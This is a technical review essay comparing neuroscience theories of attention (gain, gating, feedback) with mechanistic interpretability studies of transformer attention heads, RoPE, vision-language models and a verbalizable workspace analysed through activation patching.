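The address is harder to explain as gain, because a multiplier sets how strongly an item counts but doesn't record which register it belongs to. In these models, the query's register has to match the key's, so the result fits the matching account of attention heads at least as well as the gating account.

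The comparison with the brain is also weak on the input side. A closed input gate in a frontostriatal model keeps an item out of memory. A transformer keeps the ignored symbol in its context, and the "Ignore" in the key only stops later queries from attending to it. Both gates therefore act when the model reads from its context. Soni and colleagues chose transformers partly because they lack the brain's storage limit. This separates the difficulty of managing items from that of keeping them, but it also means that a transformer solves a somewhat different problem.

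### Models that add feedback

Feedback in the visual system carries signals from later stages of processing to earlier ones. A standard vision transformer only passes information forward, and Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that goals and motivations therefore can't affect how it processes an image. Two recent models add feedback to the transformer.

In *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, Morgan, Albanna and Herman gave a vision transformer a memory for each of four image patches. At each time step, the attention module multiplies its queries, keys and values, element by element, by the memory from the previous step. The model learned a standard laboratory task from rewards alone. It saw a cue at one of two locations, then a blank screen, then four striped patches, one of which might rotate. The cue's appearance indicated how likely it was, from 25% to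 100%, that a rotation would be at the cued location if one occurred.

Like monkeys and people, the model detected changes more often and faster at the cued location, and this advantage grew as the cue became more reliable. When the cue was fully reliable, the model detected about half of the 10° rotations at the cued location but only about 15% at the opposite one. Its attention stayed on the cued location during the blank screen, spread out when the stripes appeared, and returned just before a change could occur.

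Morgan and colleagues also altered the attention weights directly. This affected detection and reaction times when done at the time of the change, but had little effect when done at the time of the cue. In monkeys, the effect of electrically stimulating the superior colliculus, a region that helps direct gaze and attention, depends on timing in the same way.

Their comparison models all kept the memory and changed either how it entered the attention module or how the model learned.

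| Version | Effect of the cue | Attention over time |
|---|---|---|
| Memory multiplies queries, keys and values | Strong | Anticipates the change |
| Memory adds to queries, keys and values | Moderate | Weakly anticipates the change |
| Memory enters as extra tokens | Weak | No clear pattern |
| Learning from correct answers or actions instead of rewards | Little or none | Weak and unstructured |

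No version removed the memory, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback is necessary. It does suggest that multiplication helps, which makes the model weaker evidence against gain. In the additive version, softmax already turns what the memory adds to a score into a multiplier on the attention weights. The most successful version also lets the memory multiply the values, which ordinary attention heads can't do. But that version changes the queries and keys too, so it's unclear which change mattered.

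Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026) built the model in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* from convolutional layers instead of attention heads. One pathway extracts features from the image. A second pathway runs in the opposite direction, combines those features with the task, and produces maps that multiply the features the next time the model processes the image. They trained the model to name objects, mark their outlines, or both.

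The model reproduced several effects from human experiments. A cue lowered the contrast it needed to locate half of the striped patches, from 0.25 to 0.21. A cue at the wrong place raised the rotation it needed to detect a change, from 8.8° to 10.1°. When the model traced one of two curves, units in its first layer responded more strongly if their receptive fields contained the target curve, as neurons in monkey V1 do.

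Salehi and colleagues also repeated the tuning-curve analysis of McAdams and Maunsell on 883 units in a late layer. Attention made the curves taller without changing their width or preferred orientation. The network was designed to apply attention by multiplication, so this result is less surprising than it would be in a network that could have learned another method. But later layers could still have changed the shape of the curves.

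On its first pass through an image, this model uses flat attention maps that contain no information about the task or the picture. When classifying celebrity photographs as male or female, it relied heavily on hair colour in the first pass, then gave more weight to facial features and was more accurate in the second. The first pass is a useful comparison but not a proper control, because training had favoured leaving part of the work to the second. In a separate test of object recognition, adding attention sped up learning and made the model more robust.

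### Top-down signals without feedback

"Top-down" can mean that a signal comes from a goal or that it travels from later stages of processing to earlier ones. A transformer can be top-down only in the first sense. In a language model, the prompt supplies the goal. The small transformers of Soni and colleagues followed a new instruction at every step without feedback connections. A model that writes text also takes each word it produces as its next input, which forms a loop outside the network.

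Extra layers can also replace some recurrence. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps computes the same thing as a deeper feedforward network that repeats the same weights. An early layer can extract a goal from the prompt, and heads in later layers can use it to select among the features they read.

This reply answers the strongest version of the objection, that a model without feedback can't respond to goals. It does not apply to the image classifiers that Mehrani and Tsotsos tested, which received only a picture and had one fixed task. In a vision-language model, a question placed before the image could in principle affect the image tokens, but that would not establish that it strengthens features there.

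The version with memory as extra tokens performed poorly, which counts somewhat against the reply, because those tokens gave self-attention a top-down signal much as a prompt does. But that model had only one attention module and learned from sparse rewards, so it may have failed to learn a solution that a larger model would find.

Extra layers also can't change what an earlier layer has already computed. A model could therefore match an animal's behaviour on an attention task and still lack the change in early visual responses that led neuroscientists to describe attention as gain.

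### Where models and people look

Another approach compares a model's attention maps with records of where people look. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes a common version of this method. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers into one map, which is then compared with human fixations, the places where the eyes come to rest. Morgan and colleagues note that maps from DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3, can resemble the distribution of human gaze even though the model has no explicit top-down control.

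As in the Pac-Man study, such agreement doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Suppose two heads both give a weight of 0.7 to a face in a photograph, but one copies the person's identity and the other writes only that the scene contains a person. Their maps would agree equally well with human gaze. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* makes a similar point about attention maps in general, that they show how much attention tokens exchange but not what information passes between them or why.

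Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so people also move their eyes to see things more clearly. A vision transformer has no such reason to look at one place over another, because it receives every patch at the same resolution. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* points out that such models have no built-in priority for the centre of gaze, and it uses human fixations both as a training target and as a measure of likeness. If a model was trained to match fixations, its agreement with them mainly shows that the training worked.

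Gaze is an incomplete measure of attention in people, too. In Adeli and colleagues' experiment, students judged a dot at the side of a picture while looking at the picture's centre, and the trial ended if their eyes moved more than one degree. A gaze map would have shown the same point on every trial, whichever object they were attending to. The classic experiments on gain in monkeys also kept the eyes still, so that a change in a neuron's response could not come from a change in the image reaching the eye.

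## Whether heads select by feature, position or binding

Attention in the brain can favour a feature or a place, and an attention head could do either. For example, it might attend to every colour word in a text, or always to the previous token. Neither method is enough to complete "The ball is red and the cube is blue. The colour of the ball is", because "blue" is also a colour word and the right answer won't always be the fourth word.

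To answer reliably, a model has to track which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call this binding. Selecting by feature, by position or by binding gives different results when the clauses swap places.

| The head attends to | "The ball is red and the cube is blue" | "The cube is blue and the ball is red" |
|---|---|---|
| colour words | "red" and "blue" | "blue" and "red" |
| the fourth word | "red" | "blue" |
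| the colour that belongs to the ball | "red" | "red" |

### How position affects a score

GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so its heads can read position like any other feature. Pythia, Llama and many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which leaves the stream alone and rotates the query and key just before their dot product. It groups the numbers in each vector into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position *i* and a key at position *j*, one pair then adds

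|q||k| cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

to the score. Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the angle they turn per token. Only the distance between the tokens matters, because moving both by the same amount turns both arrows equally.

If the arrows start in the same direction, their lengths multiply to 4 and θ is 5° per token, the pair adds 4 to the score at a distance of 0 tokens, 2 at 12, 0 at 18 and −2 at 24. Each pair turns at its own speed, and one that turned by only 0.1° per token would still add almost 4 at a distance of 24.

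RoPE causes two problems for explanations that list only features. QK attributions give each pair of features a fixed strength, but under RoPE the strength changes with the distance between the tokens. A head can also select by distance without matching any features. If every query and every key contains the same constant part, the rotations alone can make the score peak at the previous token, and a list of matching features would not show why.

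*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) deals with the first problem by rotating the token vectors before comparing them, so that one fixed matrix per head gives the correct score at any distance. But the rotated vectors still depend on position, so a direction found this way may represent a property at a certain distance rather than the property alone.

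### A score in three parts

In the earlier example, the match on "colour word" raised the scores of both "red" and "blue", which is selection by feature. The match on "ball" raised only the score of "red", which is selection by binding.

The table adds a position part, calculated from constant arrows that turn by 5° per token and whose lengths multiply to 1. Counting the full stop as a token, the last word of the prompt comes 12 tokens after "red", 7 after "blue" and 15 after the opening "The".

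| | "red" | "blue" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature part | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Binding part | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position part | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Total score | 2.50 | 1.82 | 0.26 |
| Attention weight | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Weight without the binding part | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Weight without the position part | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Without binding, the head attends more to "blue" because it is nearer. If the two clauses swap places, the weight of "red" rises from 0.62 to 0.74, although the feature and binding parts stay the same. Without position, the prediction would be 0.67 for both orders. Real scores may not separate this neatly, because RoPE also rotates the parts of the query and key that carry features.

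### Heads that attend to a place

Many heads attend mainly to the first token. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) sorted the heads of several language models by where they attended in test sequences. Xu classed a head as first-token if it attended to the first token at least 30 times as much as a uniform baseline, and more selectively than to any other target tested. In Pythia 410M and the models with about a billion active parameters, at least 70% of heads met both criteria.

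Most attention to the first token is probably not selection, since heads often attend to it when nothing matches. A first-token head may also do something else when it finds a match, and Xu suspects that some in Pythia 1B also perform induction. Xu's selectivity figures need caution too. They reach the millions for some previous-token heads, but the formula in the paper can't exceed about 255 for a sequence of 256 tokens.

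In every model, Xu also found induction heads, usually three to six of them. Removing them damaged copying far more than removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. The content of the text determines where an induction head attends, so it does not select a fixed position.

The sparse models of Draye and colleagues show why attention patterns alone can't always separate content from distance. Their method adds a gate to every connection between two tokens. The dot product of the query and key determines the probability that the gate is open, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to zero. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction error close to a set limit.

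They set the error limit slightly above the original model's error, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for the larger OLMo-7B. OLMo kept 0.44% of its connections, twice GPT-2's share. With so few connections left, most heads in GPT-2 pass nothing to most positions, which fits the idea that much ordinary attention is idle.

Draye and colleagues then gave GPT-2 a string of letters followed by the same string without its last letter, which the model had to supply. The sparse model needed far fewer heads than the original, and these attended to the token a fixed distance back. Draye and colleagues plausibly identify them as induction heads, but when a string repeats once, every matching letter is the same distance back. A head that matched letters would therefore produce the same pattern as one that always attended a fixed number of tokens back, and only strings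 of different lengths would distinguish them.

### Selecting by category

Feature-similarity gain predicts that a head looking for fruit will favour every fruit in a list, wherever it appears. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* tests for this kind of selection by comparing keys that match a query with keys that don't:

1. Collect queries that ask for fruit, along with one set of keys at fruit words and another at other words.
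2. For each query and key, multiply every number in the query by every number in the key. This gives a matrix, q kᵀ.
3. Average the matrices for each set and subtract one average from the other. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out.
4. Split the difference into pairs of query and key directions by singular value decomposition. The number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared size is the number of dimensions the feature occupies.

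The researchers first tried the method on single heads trained to find one item among 16. They had built the items from two hidden properties, so they knew the right answer. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both properties when both fit together in the head's query and key vectors. When they did not fit, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the counts were wrong.

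They also swapped the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered directions. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention from the original item to the new one, while swapping the parts in the same number of random directions moved much less.

They then studied Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Qwen model. Some heads in these models act as filters, attending to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, fruit, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each occupied a single dimension. Swapping the parts of the keys that lay in these five dimensions moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal far more effectively than a random swap did. Of the heads discussed here, these filter heads most closely match feature-based attention. But some attention stayed on the original item after the swap, so the heads must also use something else.

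The rules in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* also describe selection by feature. A typical rule, "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", means that a Canadian city anywhere earlier in the text, followed by "speaks", makes "English" more likely. To find such rules, the researchers start from one feature in a head's output and take the 100 input features that would promote it most if the head attended to them. For each input feature, they then take the 100 query features that would attract the most attention to it. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their estimated effect on the output feature.

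Around 100 rules described most features in GPT-2 small fairly well, though the fit was generally worse in later layers. However, the test was easy because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all. They may do worse on borderline cases.

The rules also assume that the features that attract attention supply the content. The researchers note that this can fail. For example, if an output feature responds whenever the previous token is an adjective, position determines where the head attends, and "adjective" matters only for what it copies. One of their examples includes query features that seem to represent particular positions, such as the 69th. GPT-2 can have such features because it stores position in the residual stream, but a model with RoPE need not have them.

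### Selecting by binding

A model could bind "red" to "ball" in at least two ways. It could mark "red" with the word "ball" and later retrieve the colour with that mark, which researchers call the lexical mechanism. Or it could number the pairs, locate "ball" in the first pair, and retrieve that pair's colour. Both give the same answer, so correct answers can't show which one a model uses.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separates the order and lexical mechanisms with prompts that list nine objects and their boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and end with the question of which box holds the jam. To isolate order, the researchers always asked about the same object but shuffled the list, then compared the box in the matching place with the others. To isolate the lexical mechanism, they replaced "jam" with "pen" throughout the prompt and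 compared the key at box Z before and after.

The researchers did this for the nine heads in Llama that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and object identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Random swaps had almost no effect. The order result held for objects they had not used to find the directions. This is good evidence that the heads use both mechanisms at once.

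Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) reported a similar result in *Talking Heads*, an earlier study of GPT-2. They found a three-dimensional space that indexes list items by position. The model had trouble copying the right item when many items crowded this space.

Selecting the third item of a list resembles spatial attention, except that position means the item's order in the list rather than its distance in tokens. The box prompts may not fully separate order from distance. If all nine-pair prompts have the same format, the third pair is always about the same distance from the question. Inserting sentences of different lengths between the pairs would be a stronger test.

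Binding is also hard to describe as feature-similarity gain, because the feature that sets "red" apart from "blue" is its link to the ball, which "red" would lose if the text described the cube as red instead. A supporter of the gain account could treat "describes the ball" as one more feature for attention to favour, but the model would still have to attach that feature to the right colour before a later head could use it.

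### Features in a head's weights

Contrastive covariance works only for properties that a researcher has thought of in advance. Researchers can avoid this limit by using singular value decomposition on the head's own weights to split an attention score into modes, as Pan and colleagues did for vision transformers. The decomposition does not guarantee that the paired directions in a mode correspond to features.

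In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when this alignment should occur. They trained a small model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and a head that had to attend whenever the query contained one feature and the key another. After training, the two features lay along the two directions of the head's strongest mode (a pair of singular vectors). In a larger model, all 20 pairs of features that mattered to the head each lined up with their own mode.

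Their proof for a single pair shows that the match is exact if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions. Correlations between features shift the directions away from an exact match. When the researchers made the features in their small model as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and directions stayed above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Features and directions can also stay aligned when the model uses RoPE. If there are more features than a head has dimensions, some features have to share a mode.

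Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory. If modes match features, only a few modes should explain why a head attends to a given token. They used prompts like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna". In the relevant heads of Pythia-160M, one to four modes were typically enough. Rotating the directions at random removed this pattern, so differences in strength between modes can't explain it alone.

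Here, "enough" refers to the researchers' count of the fewest modes whose contributions reached the total. Contributions can be negative, so this count can leave out modes with substantial contributions. For example, if three modes contribute 5, 3 and −4, the total is 4 and the first mode alone exceeds it.

In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella use the same modes to trace attention back to its causes. They look for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head would not have attended to a token if those components had not written in those directions. They first replace the attention weight with relative attention, a token's score minus the average score of the others. In the three-part example, this is 2.50 − 1.04 = 1.46 for "red". They find the fewest modes that add up to this amount, then the fewest earlier components that do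 so within those modes. Repeating the search for each earlier head gives a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model.

Relative attention can be misleading because it doesn't show how much a single high-scoring competitor reduces a token's softmax weight. If "red" scores 2 and two other tokens score 0, its relative attention is 2 and its weight is 0.79. If the others score 5 and −5 instead, its relative attention is still 2, but its weight is only 0.05.

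Franco, Rohr and colleagues therefore revised the method to work with the attention weight itself. They treat each combination of one earlier component and one direction as a separate signal, estimate its effect on the weight, and remove the most influential signals until the weight falls below a threshold. On the task of choosing the right name, the revision cut the GPT-2 circuit from 639 connections to 154 on average, and the Gemma-2 2B circuit from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used a single direction.

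The signals varied with the prompt. In GPT-2, the circuit depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia it depended more on small changes in wording. When the researchers translated the task, the model reused many of the same components but often sent them different signals. A head can therefore select the right name using different signals on different prompts, so it is risky to label it a feature head or a binding head after a single test.

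### How much the methods leave unexplained

| Method | Main assumption | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | The researcher knows the property and can vary it alone | Whatever part of the score the chosen properties don't cover |
| Singular vectors | Features lie along a head's modes | What each mode means |
| Attention-causal communication | As above, and a small set of signals causes the attention | Signals that the head did not need to reach the threshold |
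| Rule extraction | Sparse autoencoder features are accurate, and the same features attract attention and supply content | Many of the longer patterns in later layers |
| Sparse post-training | The sparse model works like the original | Why the remaining connections exist |

Only contrastive covariance divides a score into named properties and an unexplained remainder. The researchers project the query onto the order directions, then project what is left onto the lexical directions, and calculate the score that each part produces. In their example, the head relied more on the object's identity than on its order. Part of the score remained unexplained, but they give no overall figure for this remainder. The split also depends on which property comes first, because any overlap between the two is counted towards the first.

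A head's modes together account for its whole score, but they aren't necessarily intelligible. Franco, Rohr and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the texts that activated the signal better than it fitted random texts. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma, the largest of the three models.

Across the methods, heads often select using only a few dimensions. Categories took up one dimension each in Llama, and most signals in the traced circuits used a single direction. The two studies of order found similar numbers of dimensions in different models. Object identity is an exception, needing nine or ten dimensions. These comparisons are loose because the studies mostly used different models and tasks.

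Distance may account for some of what is missing. In contrastive covariance, an effect that depends only on distance should cancel out when matching and non-matching keys are equally far from the query, leaving it in the remainder. The rotation that Franco, Rohr and colleagues use can mix distance into the signals. A rule such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English" applies at any distance.

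## Whether a task strengthens features in place or brings them in

Suppose a question makes an object's colour relevant. If the model works by gain, the "red" feature should become stronger at the position that already contains it. If heads match and copy, "red" can stay unchanged there but should increase where it is used, usually at the position that produces the answer. Researchers can distinguish these mechanisms by measuring the feature at both positions, with and without the task.

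Under causal masking, a question can change a stored feature such as "red" only if the question comes first. The same applies to vision-language models, which put image tokens and text tokens in one sequence. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* that image tokens can't benefit from instructions that appear later. So if a model always takes the image first, a question can't strengthen features in the image tokens.

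### Marking the relevant object

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) studies two models that accept text before an image, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. A separate vision encoder turns the image into tokens without access to the text, so any effect of the question must arise in the language model's layers.

Most of the images contained three simple objects, such as a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross. No two objects shared a colour or a shape, and each object filled a block of 4 × 4 image tokens. To answer the questions, the model had to count the objects with a given property, say whether such an object was present, or name the object on one side of another.

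For each task and layer, Song and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from an object's tokens whether the question made that object relevant. Accuracy was close to the chance level of 50% in early layers and peaked in middle to late ones. In control runs, they removed the question or replaced it with a list of objects that were in the image or a list of objects that were not. Probe accuracy then stayed at chance in every layer.

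To isolate this signal, they ran each image with two questions that made different objects relevant. They subtracted an object's tokens in the run where it was irrelevant from its tokens in the run where it was relevant, then averaged the differences over many images. They call the result a reference representation. It works like a mark that the model attaches to the object the question is about.

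Adding the mark to an object, or subtracting it, changed the model's answers. In one example, the model had to count the green shapes in an image that contained one, and it answered "2" when Song and colleagues added the mark to a blue cross. Across 1,000 cases per task that the model had got right before the change, such edits succeeded about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length did consistently worse. A mark extracted from one task usually worked on the others, although the spatial mark transferred poorly to counting. Marks from the synthetic images also worked on a set of 100 photographs.

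Song and colleagues picked the steering strength and the block of 15 layers that worked best on a validation set, so the success rates are close to the best case. They also found that a large enough random vector could turn a count of 1 into 0 or a "yes" into a "no", presumably by destroying the object's representation, so they kept the strength of all vectors below the level where this began.

The mark doesn't fit the gain account. Without the question, the probes found nothing at the object's tokens that distinguished relevant from irrelevant objects, so gain would have had nothing to multiply. The information about which object matters has to come from the text, and heads bring it to the object. The same vector also works on hearts and crosses of any colour, so it isn't a stronger version of the object's own properties.

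### Raising shape and colour

The second result looks much more like gain. Song and colleagues asked whether the task also changes how strongly an object's tokens represent its own colour and shape. For each colour and shape *a*, they computed a concept vector

V_a = (μ_a − μ) / |μ_a − μ|

where μ_a is the average representation of objects with that property and μ is the average over all objects. The averages came from 1,000 images without any text, so the vectors describe what the model represents before it has a task. They then measured the strength of a property as the dot product of each of the object's 16 tokens with the corresponding part of V_a, averaged over the tokens. They ran three comparisons, each on 5,000 images.

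| Test | Prompts | What became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Shape or colour | "Focus on the shape" or "Focus on the color" of each object, each compared with a list of the objects | Mainly the property the model had to focus on |
| Front or back | Describe only the shape in front, or only the one behind | The shape and colour of the selected object |
| Spatial | What is to the left, or to the right, of a landmark object | The shape and colour of the relevant object, in late layers |

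None of the prompts that raised a property named its value. "Focus on the color" doesn't contain the word "red", and the spatial questions describe only the landmark. The extra "red" therefore could not have been copied from the question and must have come from the image tokens or from something the model computed from them.

As a control, Song and colleagues also measured colours and shapes that were absent from the image. These stayed near zero in the front-or-back test and changed comparatively little in the spatial test. These results rule out the simplest additive explanation, in which the task adds one fixed "colour matters" vector to every object. A fixed vector can't depend on which colour an object has, so on average it would raise absent colours as much as present ones.

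The controls are less informative about suppression. Compared with the colour prompt, the shape prompt raised each object's own shape and lowered its own colour, but it lowered absent shapes and raised absent colours. Song and colleagues take the reversed signs as evidence that the model actively suppresses properties. But they measured every concept vector from a common average, so the six shape vectors tend to point away from one another. If they are evenly spread, raising "square" by 1 automatically lowers each other shape by 0.2. The drop in absent shapes could therefore be a by-product of raising the shape that is present.

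The spatial test also lacks a neutral condition. It compares an object's tokens when that object is relevant with the same tokens when another object is relevant. A difference could mean that the model strengthens the relevant object, weakens the irrelevant one, or does both.

In the spatial task, shape and colour began to rise several layers after a probe could first detect the mark. Song and colleagues suggest that middle layers identify the relevant object and later layers sharpen its properties. If they are right, the mark might control how much the later layers amplify those properties. One could test this by adding the mark to an irrelevant object in a middle layer and checking whether that object's colour becomes stronger in later layers.

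To test whether the late changes matter for the answer, the researchers froze the relevant object's tokens from a given layer onward, so later layers could read them but not update them. They then compared the logit of the relevant object's colour with that of the other object's colour. Freezing reduced this gap whichever layer it started from, even the final ones, making the model less confident in the correct answer. The results for shape were similar. But freezing blocks every update to those tokens, including any unrelated to colour or shape, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rise in these properties.

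A more specific test was to add or subtract a concept vector in late layers. At the relevant object's tokens, adding the relevant colour or shape widened the logit gap and subtracting it narrowed the gap. The same intervention had a much smaller range of effects at the irrelevant object's tokens. So the strength of a property at the relevant object influences the answer, regardless of how the model normally raises that strength.

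### A workspace for things the model can report

The second line of evidence comes from the position where a language model produces its answer. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Mazaheri (2026) summarises the relevant findings in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, a single-author preprint that builds on their work. Gurnee and colleagues identified a set of directions in the residual stream whose contents the model can report in words, which they called a verbalizable workspace. A property that a text implies but does not state, such as its language, is more present in the workspace when the task requires the model to use it flexibly. Some attention heads relay workspace contents from one position to another, and ablating them disrupts behaviour that depends on the relay.

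These findings leave open how a quantity gets into the workspace. The word "gate" suggests that the quantity is already present at the position before it is admitted. That would be close to gain, because the task would only make an existing representation strong enough to report. Mazaheri presents this as his own hypothesis, not as a claim by Gurnee and colleagues. Alternatively, heads may gather the quantity from elsewhere. According to Mazaheri, the relay analysis did not settle which explanation is right, partly because Gurnee and colleagues ablated the relay heads at every position and did not test whether relaying depends on the task.

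Both papers use a Jacobian lens to see what a layer contains. For each layer, the lens has a matrix that records how a small change in that layer's stream changes the final stream, averaged over many texts. Multiplying the stream by this matrix and then applying the model's final normalization and output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Mazaheri used the rank of the right word, such as "Japanese", as the main measure. Gurnee and colleagues define workspace content more strictly, and the correlation between their definition and Mazaheri's measure was only 0.24.

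### Five instructions for one passage

Mazaheri's main model was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt began with a table that assigned letters to four languages, such as K to Japanese and V to Swedish. A short passage in one of those languages came next. Only the instruction at the end varied.

| Condition | Instruction | Role of the passage's language |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Write the next sentence | Needed, but not part of the answer |
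| Report | What language is the passage written in? | The answer itself |
| Flexible | What symbol corresponds to the language of the passage? | Needed to look up the answer |
| Control | Does the passage contain a question mark? | Not needed |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish. Which symbol is it? | Replaced by another language |

The right language ranked higher in the flexible condition than in the control condition. The model answered 94% of trials correctly in both, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. The right language also ranked higher in the flexible condition than in the supplied one, where the model had to use the table but didn't have to identify the language. Mazaheri ran that second comparison on four models, and the flexible condition ranked the right language higher in all of them.

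Yet a linear probe could read the language at the end of the prompt even when the task didn't need it. Mazaheri trained one probe on four conditions together, excluding the supplied one, and tested it on new passages. It picked the right language out of 20 in 57.5% of control trials and 80.8% of report trials, compared with 9% when the same procedure used shuffled labels. Some information about the language therefore reaches the end of the prompt whatever the task, and a probe can read more of it when the task needs it.

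To find out where it comes from, Mazaheri used activation patching, replacing the stream at the end of the prompt with the stream from a run on a passage in another language. Mazaheri then measured how far the other language had risen in the lens's ranking three to five layers later. The effect peaked at layer 39, where it was 25 to 38 times as large, depending on the passages paired, as at any layer tested below a window in the middle of the network. The lowest confidence bound on this ratio was 17, which is the basis for the claim that the variable is at least 17 times as concentrated in the window as below it. In the control condition, the ratio was only about 4, compared with 30 in the flexible condition for the same pairing.

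Patching only the attention output of layer 39 shows how much of this the heads supplied. It improved the other language's rank about 41-fold when the task needed the language and about 1.25-fold when it did not, or 1.61 and 0.10 on a logarithmic scale where 1 means a tenfold improvement. Averaged over four pairings, patching the attention output gave 1.62 on this scale, 85% of the 1.91 from patching the whole stream. The MLP in that layer had the opposite effect, at −0.40. The effects of separate patches can interact, so these numbers need not add up.

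Patching the stream also changed the model's answers. Suppose the target passage is in Japanese, and its table assigns K to Japanese and Z to Turkish. If the patch brings in "Turkish" from another run, the model should answer Z, even though the other run's table assigned Turkish a different letter. With patches at layer 39, the model chose the predicted letter 30 to 40 percentage points more often than it chose the average wrong alternative. Patches at layer 33 or below had no such effect. The layer 39 patch must have carried the language and not just the other run's answer. It also did some damage, since overall accuracy fell to 55%.

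### How far the gathering result goes

Mazaheri warns that the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. On a percentile scale, the difference between rank 1 and rank 25 in a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens is only 0.0001. The 17-fold concentration disappears on that scale, where the estimated ratio is between 1.1 and 2.7 and 1 can't be ruled out. A weak effect in early layers also doesn't prove that the variable is absent there, because the model might store it in a form that the lens can't read or that patching destroys.

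A shift in the lens's ranking is also a poor guide to what the model uses. In one set of 80 trials, patching the whole stream, the attention output or a single head at layer 39 shifted the ranking by amounts within 12% of one another, but the effects on the candidate answers' scores differed by a factor of 7.4. Patching the whole stream made the model switch to the predicted letter in 29 trials, while patching the attention output did so in only one. Attention therefore appears to carry most of the readable variable, but not to be enough on its own to determine the answer.

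Mazaheri did not find the source either. Patching the end of the passage transferred nothing to the answer position, perhaps because evidence of the language is spread throughout the passage. The heads may still be copying the language's name. Mazaheri argues that they can't be, since the passage never names its language, but the table names all four languages. A head could have matched what the model inferred from the passage with "Japanese" in the table and copied the name from there.

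The design also rules out the version of the gain account in which the task strengthens "Japanese" at its source. The table and the passage come before the instruction, so the task could not have affected the feature there. Mazaheri accepts that a gate may still act between the source and the answer. Such a gate would multiply the signal passed along, as an attention weight does, without changing the feature at its source.

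Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, found a similar pattern with different methods. Their prompts listed three facts about which arrows were present in a small diagram, then asked about one of them. They edited the stream from the instruction onward so that the model behaved as if it had to read Fact 2, while the written instruction still referred to Fact 1. The positions containing the facts came earlier and did not change. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the answer switched in all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. One late head in Gemma had responded mostly to Fact 1 at the last position. After the edit, Fact 2's share of its response rose by 97 percentage points, as the model brought in Fact 2 instead.

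These results don't contradict those of Song and colleagues. The model has to select from fixed representations when the question comes last, but when the question comes first, it can mark the relevant object and raise its properties before anything reads them. Whether it raises them by gain is a separate problem.

### Slope and intercept

Song and colleagues report only the average change in a property's strength, and an average can rise because the model multiplies the property or because it adds a constant amount to it. The test is to measure a feature's strength in many inputs without the task, measure it again with the task, and fit a line:

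strength with the task = intercept + slope × strength without it

Gain predicts a slope above 1 and an intercept of zero. A constant addition predicts a slope of 1 and an intercept above zero.

| Strength without the task | Multiplied by 1.3 | Increased by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Testing only inputs with a strength of 2.0 would not distinguish the two cases. Inputs with a strength of 1.0 should also be tested, since they would give 1.3 in one case and 1.6 in the other.

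A constant addition is a realistic possibility even though the absent-colour controls rule out a fixed vector for all objects. An MLP might detect that an object is red and add a set amount of "red" whenever colour matters. Pale red and bright red objects would then receive the same boost and blue objects would receive none, which would produce the same control results. Distinguishing this from gain would require images with weaker and stronger versions of the same colour, but Song and colleagues gave every object one of six standard colours.

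The intercept depends on where zero is. Song and colleagues subtracted the average object when they made their concept vectors, but not from the representations they measured, so an object with no red in it need not score zero. Suppose it scores 5. Red strengths of 1.0 and 2.0 are then measured as 6.0 and 7.0, and multiplying the strengths by 1.3 changes the scores to 6.3 and 7.6. The slope is still 1.3, but the intercept is −1.5 instead of 0. The slope is therefore safer to rely on, unless the researchers first establish what an object scores when the feature is absent.

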